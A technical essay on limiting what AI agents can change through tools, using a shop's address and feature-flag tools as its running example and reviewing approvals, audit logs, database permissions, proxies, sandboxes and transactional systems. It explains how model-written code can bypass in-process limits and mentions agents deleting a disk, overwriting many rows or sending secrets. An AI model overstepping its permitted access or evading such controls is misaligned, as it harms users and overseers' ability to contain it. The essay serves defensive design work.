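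Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

The earlier estimate for the shop was roughly 9 wrong writes in 1,000 calls. If staff approving the writes caught 13.6% of the wrong ones, about 8 would remain. Support staff who know the customer might do better than hired testers, but a wrong address is much harder to spot than a command that plainly deletes everything. Approval is therefore a poor substitute for the limits in the code.

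Asking for approval may work better for a few large decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes and 3% of individual permission requests, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways to ask less often, such as grouping related actions into one decision or asking only when an action would reach outside a restricted environment. In the shop, a pause within the 5% and ten-minute limits would run without a prompt, and a person would have to approve extending it.

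The prompt should show the old value, the new value and the number of customers affected. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve privileged commands and database changes without checking them. This fits the advice but doesn't prove that seeing the comparison makes people more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making clear whether an action is reversible. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue, so the shop should still require approval for the eleventh action after ten quick clicks.

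### Recording the old value

A log can't prevent a wrong change, but it can turn a permanent one into a temporary one if it contains the value that the change replaced. Inside the transaction in `set_address`, before and after the update, the handler can add:

```python
old = session.scalar(select(Customer.address)
                     .where(Customer.id == self._customer_id)
                     .with_for_update())        # lock the row, then read it
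# ... the update and the row check ...
session.add(AuditEntry(actor=self._actor, conversation=self._conversation,
                       tool="change_address", row=self._customer_id,
                       old=old, new=new))
```

The lock prevents another change between the read and the write, which would leave the wrong old value in the log. The log entry is in the same transaction as the update, so the database saves both or neither. A refused call therefore leaves no entry, so the handler should record refusals in a separate transaction. These records are useful because a run of row-count errors is often the first sign of a faulty tool.

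Google Cloud recommends logging the tool, the exact command the model generated, whether the program executed it or a person approved it, and the user and session behind the request. This list is good for finding out who caused a change, but it doesn't include the old value, so the staff would have to look for customer 1182's previous address in a backup. The session-aware blog post adds the approval's identifier, which connects a change to the click that allowed it.

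All this takes little work compared with the other steps, yet only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit what their agents do. A log of old addresses is also personal data, so the shop needs a date for deleting the entries.

### Checking handlers automatically

Every step so far depends on a developer remembering to take it. Adam and colleagues at Brown University built a prototype that checks part of this automatically. It examines tools written in Rust for effects such as writing a file or sending data over a network.

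1. A static analysis, which examines code without running it, follows every path from the tool's entry point to library functions that have an effect. The result is a synopsis, a short list such as "the argument `path` reaches a file write".
2. The tool's developer replaces each of those functions with a sandboxed version, a thin wrapper that checks a policy at the moment of the call. For a file write, the wrapper can compare the actual path with the permitted folder, which the static analysis can't know in advance.
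3. The analysis runs again and confirms that no effect remains outside a wrapper and that nothing in the tool alters the policy on its way there.
4. When the model requests a call, the agent program compares the synopsis with the current policy. It then blocks the call or sends it to the tool with the limits for that call.

The approach assumes that the user, the policy and the wrapper library are trustworthy, but that the model may be confused or influenced by injected text. It also covers a negligent developer whose tool does more than described, but not someone who tampers with the machine, the operating system or the compiled program. If the tool runs on someone else's machine, a complete system would need hardware that can prove the running program is the one that was analyzed.

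The researchers tested the prototype on a real tool server for programming assistants, whose file-writing tool did not originally restrict writes to a particular folder. They recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection, so that differences in the model's behaviour couldn't affect the comparison. Each of the three scenarios had a harmless and a harmful version. In the harmful versions, the model saved a file in the wrong folder, the tool secretly sent usage figures to an outside server, or the agent published a secret key together with a project.

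| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with a wrapper around each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox failed because its policy couldn't vary with the task. It blocked an edit to a settings file that the user had asked the agent to make, and it allowed network traffic that was harmless in one session but leaked data in another. Static analysis alone was too strict because it had to treat a file write as if it could go anywhere.

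The researchers designed all six cases themselves, so the perfect score shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is. An "oracle" also supplied the correct policy for every prompt, so the test didn't address the hard problem of how to get such a policy. Adam and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest that a language model might write the policies. Enforcement would then still be deterministic, but the policies might be wrong.

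The shop could use only part of this. Its tools are in Python, for which the researchers expect reliable analysis to be much harder and false alarms more common. The analysis covers only code in the tool's own language, not databases, shell commands or web services. It could show that `change_address` contacts a database, but not that the update lacks a condition. A write to a flag in memory calls no file or network function, so the analysis would miss it unless the developer labeled `flags.set` as an effect. Within those limits, the idea suits in-process tools well, because the shop owns all the code and could reject any new handler that uses the session without going through `AddressEditor`.

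### Where narrowing stops

These designs depend on every handler being correct, and handlers are easy to get wrong. For example, Google's samples include a database tool with a policy setting, `select_only`, that is supposed to restrict the model to queries that begin with `SELECT`. The Python version applies the restriction when the setting is on, but the Java version has the test backwards and applies it only when the setting is off. A developer who copied the Java version and turned the setting on would have no restriction. Even the Python version checks only the first word, and in many databases a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data.

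A test that sends a forbidden query and checks that it is refused would catch the Java mistake in seconds. But someone has to write one for every limit in every handler, and the number of handlers tends to grow. If each new tool has a 2% chance of a serious undetected flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 4% with the shop's two tools and about 45% with 30. A flawed handler runs in the shop's process with the shop's database account, so the narrow handles in the other 29 don't limit what it can do.

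This approach fails if the tool evaluates code, because Python the model writes can bypass the handle, the row check and the expiry time as easily as it could change `ALLOWED`.

Inspecting the code before it runs doesn't restore the limits, because a short command can run a long program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Anthropic found that about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written rules to approve some shell commands in advance. Many of those rules approve any command that starts with `python` or `node`, which in practice is almost the same as approving everything.

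## Designs that put the state behind a boundary

Code the model writes can bypass any limit inside its own process, so the shop has to put the limit somewhere the code can't reach. Many developers would start with a container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files, running programs and the network. A container still shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine.

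### Why a container around the shop isn't enough

A security boundary separates components with different levels of trust. In every arrangement in Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, the application built with its Agent SDK runs inside the boundary. This works well for a coding agent, because the application is little more than the agent. But the shop's agent is part of the shop, so the container holds the handlers, the flags, and the database sessions and password. A wrong `set_flag` call changes the same object as it would without the container. The shop also needs a database connection, so the container has to allow one, and a faulty `update_customer` call can use it to overwrite 50,000 addresses.

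The container is still worth having because it protects other programs on the machine and any files outside the container. Protecting the shop's own state requires a boundary between the agent and that state.

### Database accounts and row-level security

The database already runs in its own process and checks every statement it receives, but the whole shop shares the `scott` account. The shop can give the agent an account of its own:

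```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, address), UPDATE (address)
  ON customers TO support_agent;
```

This account can read two columns and write one, so the database rejects any SQL a handler sends through it to delete a customer or set an administrator attribute. This reduces the number of fields the agent can change from 600,000 to 50,000.

Row-level security can reduce it to one. The table's owner writes a policy, which is a condition that the database applies to each row:

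```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY one_customer ON customers TO support_agent
  USING (id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers and accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row-level security policies, and a table's owner normally does too. If the shop created its tables through the `scott` account, then `scott` owns them and is normally exempt. This suits the checkout, which has to read every customer's row. But if a developer adds a policy and leaves the agent on `scott`, the policy won't restrict the agent, and no error message will warn the developer.

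A table's owner can make itself subject to the table's row security policies by setting `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. This helps against a faulty handler, but it wouldn't contain code that can send arbitrary SQL, because the owner can also turn row security off. The agent's account should therefore not own anything in the database.

The policy above also depends on `app.customer_id`, so it matters who sets that value. Crunchy Data's *Row Level Security for Tenants in Postgres* compares two ways to identify the tenant. If each tenant has its own database account, the policy can check the account's name, and nobody can change identity without another login. However, connecting as a different account for each request adds a lot of overhead and rules out many connection management tools, so Crunchy Data uses a session variable instead. In 2ndQuadrant's *Application users vs. Row Level Security*,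 the application sets such a variable with an ordinary command, `SET my.username = 'tomas'`.

Any code that can send SQL can send that command too. If the agent has an `execute_sql` tool, the model can set the variable to another customer's number, and the policy will permit the change. The variable is much more useful with a fixed tool, where the handler takes the number from the support request and the model supplies only the address. If the handler's update lacks its `WHERE` clause, the database changes one row instead of 50,000. The handler should use `SET LOCAL`, which lasts only for the current transaction. Otherwise a reused connection could carry customer 1182's number into the next request.

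A shop could also log in as one account and switch to another with `SET ROLE`, but code that can send SQL can switch back. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-10978*, a security notice, describes a flaw that could reset such a session to the wrong account and let users see or change the wrong rows. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-10976* describes another that could make the database apply the wrong row policies when it planned a query under one role and reused it under another. Two earlier fixes had missed these cases. PostgreSQL has fixed both flaws, but they are a good reason to give the agent a separate login instead of switching roles on a shared connection.

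Row policies also don't control access to individual columns. In *Multi-Tenant Isolation in PostgreSQL*, Songolo describes a bug in his own subscription platform that let any signed-in user move their account to a paid plan, become an administrator or join another tenant, because the writes satisfied every policy he had written. This is one developer's account, but the mechanism is plausible. The column permissions in the first listing would have blocked these writes.

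### Flag permissions, approvals and delayed deletion

A flag service can limit the agent in a similar way if the agent's access token grants fewer permissions than a staff member's. ZenML's *Building a Production-Ready MCP Server for AI Agents to Manage Feature Flags* (2025) summarises how DevCycle, which sells a flag service, built a tool server for coding agents. Agents can use the server to switch off a production feature that seems to be causing errors, which is the same job `set_flag` does.

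DevCycle prefers a remote server because it can issue tokens that expire and permit only certain actions, while a server on the developer's machine might have access to all her files. The team also shortened the list of tools and questioned whether anyone would want an agent to delete a whole project.

The server remembers which project the user is working on, so the model doesn't have to name it in every call and risk getting it wrong. But if the model selects the wrong project at the start, every later call goes to that project too. The shop avoids this if its own code selects the project.

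A token that can change any production flag is still too broad for the shop. The agent could instead hold a token that can only propose changes, and the service would keep each proposal until a staff member approves it. An approval step in the shop's own process is weaker, because model-written code running there could approve its own proposal. Putting the step in the service prevents this only if the shop's process holds no token that can approve changes. Staff could still approve a proposal without reading it carefully.

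A service can safeguard deletion in a similar way, by hiding the item at once and having a scheduled job remove it later. Railway delays the deletion of disks by 48 hours, though its customers found that not every kind of deletion seemed to have this delay. For the delay to work, every route to deletion must use it, and the agent must have no permission to shorten it. In the shop's database, the agent's account could be allowed to fill in a `deleted_at` column but not to delete rows.

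The right delay depends on how quickly someone would notice the loss. People notice a missing disk within hours, but they might not notice a missing customer record until that customer next places an order, so single rows may need a delay of months.

Delayed deletion doesn't protect values that the agent overwrites. To protect them, the shop can use a trigger, a function that the database runs whenever a row changes. The trigger copies each old address into a history table that the agent's account can't write to directly. This is more reliable than having a handler save the copy, because a bug in the handler could skip that step but wouldn't stop the trigger from running.

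### A separate process that holds the credentials

All these permissions restrict the agent only if its code holds no login but the agent's own. As long as the handlers run in the shop's process, `scott`'s session is in the same memory, and model-written code could use that session instead of the agent's. The agent therefore has to run in a separate process that never receives `scott`'s password.

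Anthropic recommends going further and keeping credentials out of the agent's process. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, a program outside the agent's boundary that adds the credentials and forwards the requests. The agent's code can't leak credentials it never receives, but it can still use them through the proxy, so the protection depends on which requests the proxy accepts.

A list of permitted websites is often too broad. PocketOS's agent deleted a disk through the same company that managed its web domains, so a proxy that permitted all requests to that company would have forwarded the deletion. A stricter proxy has to read each request, which is difficult because most traffic is encrypted. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, and the agent's environment has to trust the proxy's certificate. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox doesn't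 decrypt traffic and checks only the host name that the program gives.

The alternative is a custom tool that passes a narrow request to a service outside the boundary. In Anthropic's example, an agent sends Git commands to a tool, and a program on the host adds the login before it contacts the remote repository. The shop's version could be a small change service that accepts two requests:

```
POST /pause      {"method": "gift_cards"}
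POST /address    {"ticket": "...", "address": "..."}
```

The change service runs under its own operating-system account. It holds the flag service's token and the `support_agent` login, and it applies the earlier limits of 5% of customers and ten minutes. Code in the agent's process can't edit these limits.

The ticket identifies the customer. It can't be a simple number, because the agent's code could try other numbers. The shop can sign each ticket cryptographically and give it an expiry time. The agent program can attach the ticket to the request, so the model never needs to see it.

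This design also means that the shop has to keep its flags in a shared store that all four workers read.

Moving a tool out of the process doesn't always require rewriting it. In the server that Microsoft built with Novo Nordisk, the tools saved their results in shared storage instead of in the server's memory. The developers could therefore call a tool in the same process during development and in another process later, through a class that hides where the tool runs. Moving tools to a private container left fewer of them on the public server. However, someone reviewing the code can't tell from the call alone which boundary applies.

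The proxy must also be the agent process's only route to the network. Some programs ignore proxy settings. The `fetch` function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, does so by default. If the agent's container can reach the network only through a local socket connected to the proxy, these programs fail to connect instead of bypassing the proxy.

### A sandbox for code the model writes

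A tool like Tidewave's `project_eval` is meant to run code that nobody planned for, so it can't be reduced to two narrow requests, and the code it runs needs a sandbox.

The simplest kind runs the code in the application's own interpreter and restricts what it can do there. This approach has a poor record, and the maintainers of Java and Node.js advise against relying on it. From its first version, Java included a Security Manager that could stop code from opening files or network connections. Java's developers marked it for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24 in 2025, explaining that few server applications used it and that it took a lot of work to maintain. The Node.js documentation warns that the `vm` module, which runs code with a separate set of global variables, is not a security mechanism and that developers shouldn't use it for untrusted code.

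Two newer techniques run the code inside the app's process but give it its own memory. An isolate is a separate instance of a language engine, with its own objects, so code in one isolate can't hold a reference to an object in another. A WebAssembly module is a compiled program that can use only its own block of memory and call only the functions its host supplies. Both usually start within milliseconds. Their safety depends on the engine having no serious flaws and on which functions the host supplies. If the shop supplies a function that can set any flag, the sandboxed code can change all 40.

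The other options move the code out of the process.

| Sandbox | What separates the code from the shop | What they still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate or WebAssembly module | The language engine | The process and the engine | Usually milliseconds to start |
| Restricted process | Operating-system rules on files and network | The kernel | Little setup, no container image |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel | An image to build and maintain |
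| gVisor | A program that handles most system calls itself | The kernel, with limited access | Extra work on each system call |
| Firecracker virtual machine | Its own kernel, with support from the processor | The software that runs virtual machines | Under 125 ms to start and under 5 MiB of extra memory |

gVisor and virtual machines reduce the risk that a flaw in the shared kernel lets code escape. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its safety depends on the software that manages it and emulates its hardware. Virtual machines can add little memory overhead. A hundred Firecracker machines would use less than 500 MiB beyond what the programs inside them use.

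An empty sandbox is safe but not very useful. To let the model investigate a problem with the flags, the shop has to copy the 40 values into the sandbox and read the result when the code finishes. Each route in or out needs its own checks, as Semantic Kernel's exposed download function showed. Even a read-only copy is a risk if it contains passwords, which Anthropic warns are common in code directories.

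Code in the sandbox can read the copied flags and calculate a better configuration, but it can't apply one. Something outside the sandbox has to decide whether to accept the result. Anthropic suggests a similar arrangement for files, called an overlay filesystem, in which the agent's changes go into a separate layer that a person can inspect, apply or discard.

### Propose, then commit

The same idea works for flags and database rows. The agent writes a proposal, and ordinary code checks it and changes the live data. For coding agents, dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, builds this on event sourcing, a method in which a program records every change in a log that only grows and works out the current state by replaying it. ESAA works as follows:

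1. The agent returns a JSON message with its result or a proposed change. It has no permission to write to the project or the log.
2. An ordinary program checks the message against a schema and the rules for that kind of task.
3. The program writes the files and adds an entry to the log.
4. It replays the log and compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, with the stored state. A mismatch reveals a change that didn't go through the log.

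The order of operations within step 3 matters if the program crashes halfway. The paper's principle is to record an event before any irreversible effect, but its description of the pipeline puts the file write first. A crash between the write and the recording would leave a changed file with no record of the change.

dos Santos Filho tried the design on two projects. The first was a small website with 9 tasks and 49 logged events. The second was a dashboard for a clinic, on which four agents worked in parallel for about 15 hours. It produced 86 events, and 31 of its 50 tasks were complete when the paper reported on it. The overhead was small, at an estimated 200 to 500 extra tokens per call to a model, less than a second per event, and about 15 KB for the larger log.

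The program never rejected a message in either project. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that the agents kept to the required format, but it also means the projects didn't test whether the checks would stop a bad change. The second project's log had 5 types of event instead of 15 and no longer recorded each file write, so an investigator would have to infer the writes from the surrounding entries.

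Two related systems use the same approach. In *ESAA-Security* (2026), agents run 95 checks on a program's code but can't change the audit's state themselves. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) carries information from one coding agent to another, and its case study covers 570 events in a single workspace. The paper leaves to future work the hash chains and signatures that would make tampering with the log detectable. A shop using such a log should therefore keep it where the agent's process can't write to it.

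Proposals have a problem that immediate writes mostly avoid, which is that the data can change while they wait. Suppose the agent reads customer 1182's address and proposes a correction. While a staff member reviews it, the customer logs in and enters a newer address herself. The shop can detect this by including the old value in the update:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET address = :new
WHERE id = 1182 AND address = :old;
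```

If the address has changed, the statement matches no rows, and the shop can ask the agent to start again. A database branch, a copy that records its own changes, needs the same check before anyone merges it.

### Transactional systems for agents

Several recent systems extend this from one row to a whole task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of tests. Atomix gives each tool an adapter, a short piece of code that declares which data a call touches and what kind of effect it has. It runs reversible actions immediately and undoes them if the task fails. It delays actions such as changes to values in memory, and irreversible ones such as emails, until the task succeeds.

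One test included 500 emails that the agent should not have sent because the task had failed or its data was out of date. Atomix sent none of them, an unprotected agent sent all 500, and a common method that undoes earlier steps after a failure sent 400, since an email can't be undone. Two older methods also sent none once the researchers had written special code for the email tool. Every method delivered the test's 500 valid emails.

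In another test, four agents worked on the same shop orders, some trying to cancel an order and others trying to change its address. Without coordination, they made about 5 conflicting changes per run. Locking the data during each tool call hardly helped, because the data was unlocked between an agent's read and its write, while the model was generating its next call. Atomix, which checks before committing whether anything the agent read has since changed, had no conflicts in 100 runs.

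Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail in 30 retail tasks from τ-bench. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftover effects, compared with 0% to 7% for most alternatives. Restoring an earlier checkpoint and repeating the work, a simpler method, completed 53%, so the test doesn't show that Atomix recovers better than the simpler method.

These results depend on correct adapters. When the researchers labelled the email tool as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. The right label also isn't always obvious. Switching off `card_payments` is reversible, but under that label it would take effect at once, so customers couldn't pay while the agent finished its task. The shop should label the flag as a change to delay.

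Atomix runs in the same process as the program that manages the agents, and it controls only the calls that pass through its adapters. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the system behind a process boundary, with a separate service holding the record of the task. File changes go into a temporary copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also tracks which results the agent derived from which sources, so it can detect a password that the agent has summarised and is about to send. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks all of this together.

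Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows, each ending in a harmful action such as deleting many files or sending out a secret. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. Nine kinds of existing defence, each tried on five of the workflows, stopped 14 in total and detected another 5 too late. The workflows match the risks Cordon was built for, so its perfect score is more a check that the design works than a prediction of how it will perform in practice. The same agent scored 90.0% on part of τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, so Cordon didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work.

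Discarding a failed change took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. But Cordon can undo only changes that go through it, so a transaction can protect only state that is behind the boundary. If `set_flag` wrote to an object in a worker's memory, Cordon would have to block the call or record that it couldn't undo the change.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, instead use the model's own confidence to decide what to commit. Their system analyses data in cycles and keeps a cycle's result only if it passes validation. One test scores the answer by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of their product, 0.36, or about 0.71. The system calculates the score with and without the evidence it has gathered. If the score barely changes, the answer probably doesn't rest on the evidence,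 and the system tries again.

In preliminary tests, the system did 10.6% better than leading agents on data-analysis benchmarks. These benchmarks measure how often answers are right, not how much damage the system prevents. The method could catch accidental mistakes, but it is a poor basis for a security boundary because an attacker who can plant text in the evidence might raise the score of a harmful answer.

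### How much time a boundary costs

Speed is one of the stated reasons for running tools in the application's process. Suppose a task needs 20 tool calls, one per turn, the model takes 2 seconds per turn, and calling another process adds 1 millisecond per call. The boundary then adds 20 milliseconds to a 40-second task, or 0.05%.

The table replaces the assumed millisecond with the transport timings from Rodrigues and Vas and the start-up time of a Firecracker machine.

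| Where the tool runs | Extra time per call | Extra time for 20 calls | Share of 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child process, over a pipe | 0.01 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.0005% |
| Same machine, over HTTP | 0.39 ms | 7.8 ms | 0.02% |
| Another host (modelled) | 30 ms | 600 ms | 1.5% |
| A new virtual machine for each call | Up to 125 ms | Up to 2.5 s | Up to 6% |

The 2 seconds per turn is also an assumption, and models vary in speed. Mohammadi and colleagues measured about 0.7 seconds for a call to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. At that speed, 20 turns take 14 seconds, and running the tools on another host adds about 4%. The timings for Cordon imply between 4 and 5 seconds per call for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, so the boundary would add an even smaller percentage.

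Checking and staging changes can take far longer than communication. Atomix adds only about 7 microseconds per step, but it doesn't cross a process boundary. Cordon's control code takes up 22% to 23% of the running time, or roughly 4 seconds per task, not counting the wait for approvals. Much of that time may go to copying files, because Cordon copies the working directory before it runs a command. Tasks still finished sooner with Cordon because the model made fewer calls. This was partly because Cordon cut harmful workflows short, which wouldn't speed up an ordinary task.

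The speed argument is stronger for tools that make many small requests within one call. Model-written code that reads all 50,000 customer rows one at a time across a boundary, at 1 millisecond each, takes 50 seconds. The usual solution is to request the rows in batches or run the code next to a copy of the data. A game engine that needs a result within one frame might be unable to do either.

### Permitted changes that are wrong

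Suppose customer 1182 writes that she has moved to flat 21, and the model enters flat 12. Her parcel goes to a neighbour even though the ticket is valid, the change service accepts the request, and the database permits the agent's account to write that column of that row. If the shop uses a log, it records the change accurately and the hashes match.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with 22 changes that broke the application's rules but were otherwise valid, and it committed all 22. When they added a function that checked those rules before each commit, it committed none. Somebody had to write the rules first, though, which is hard for an address. A postcode lookup can reject a flat that doesn't exist, but it would accept the wrong flat if that flat exists, as flat 12 does.

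Boundaries are better at keeping the agent from using a more powerful tool than the task needs, because the agent's process no longer has one.
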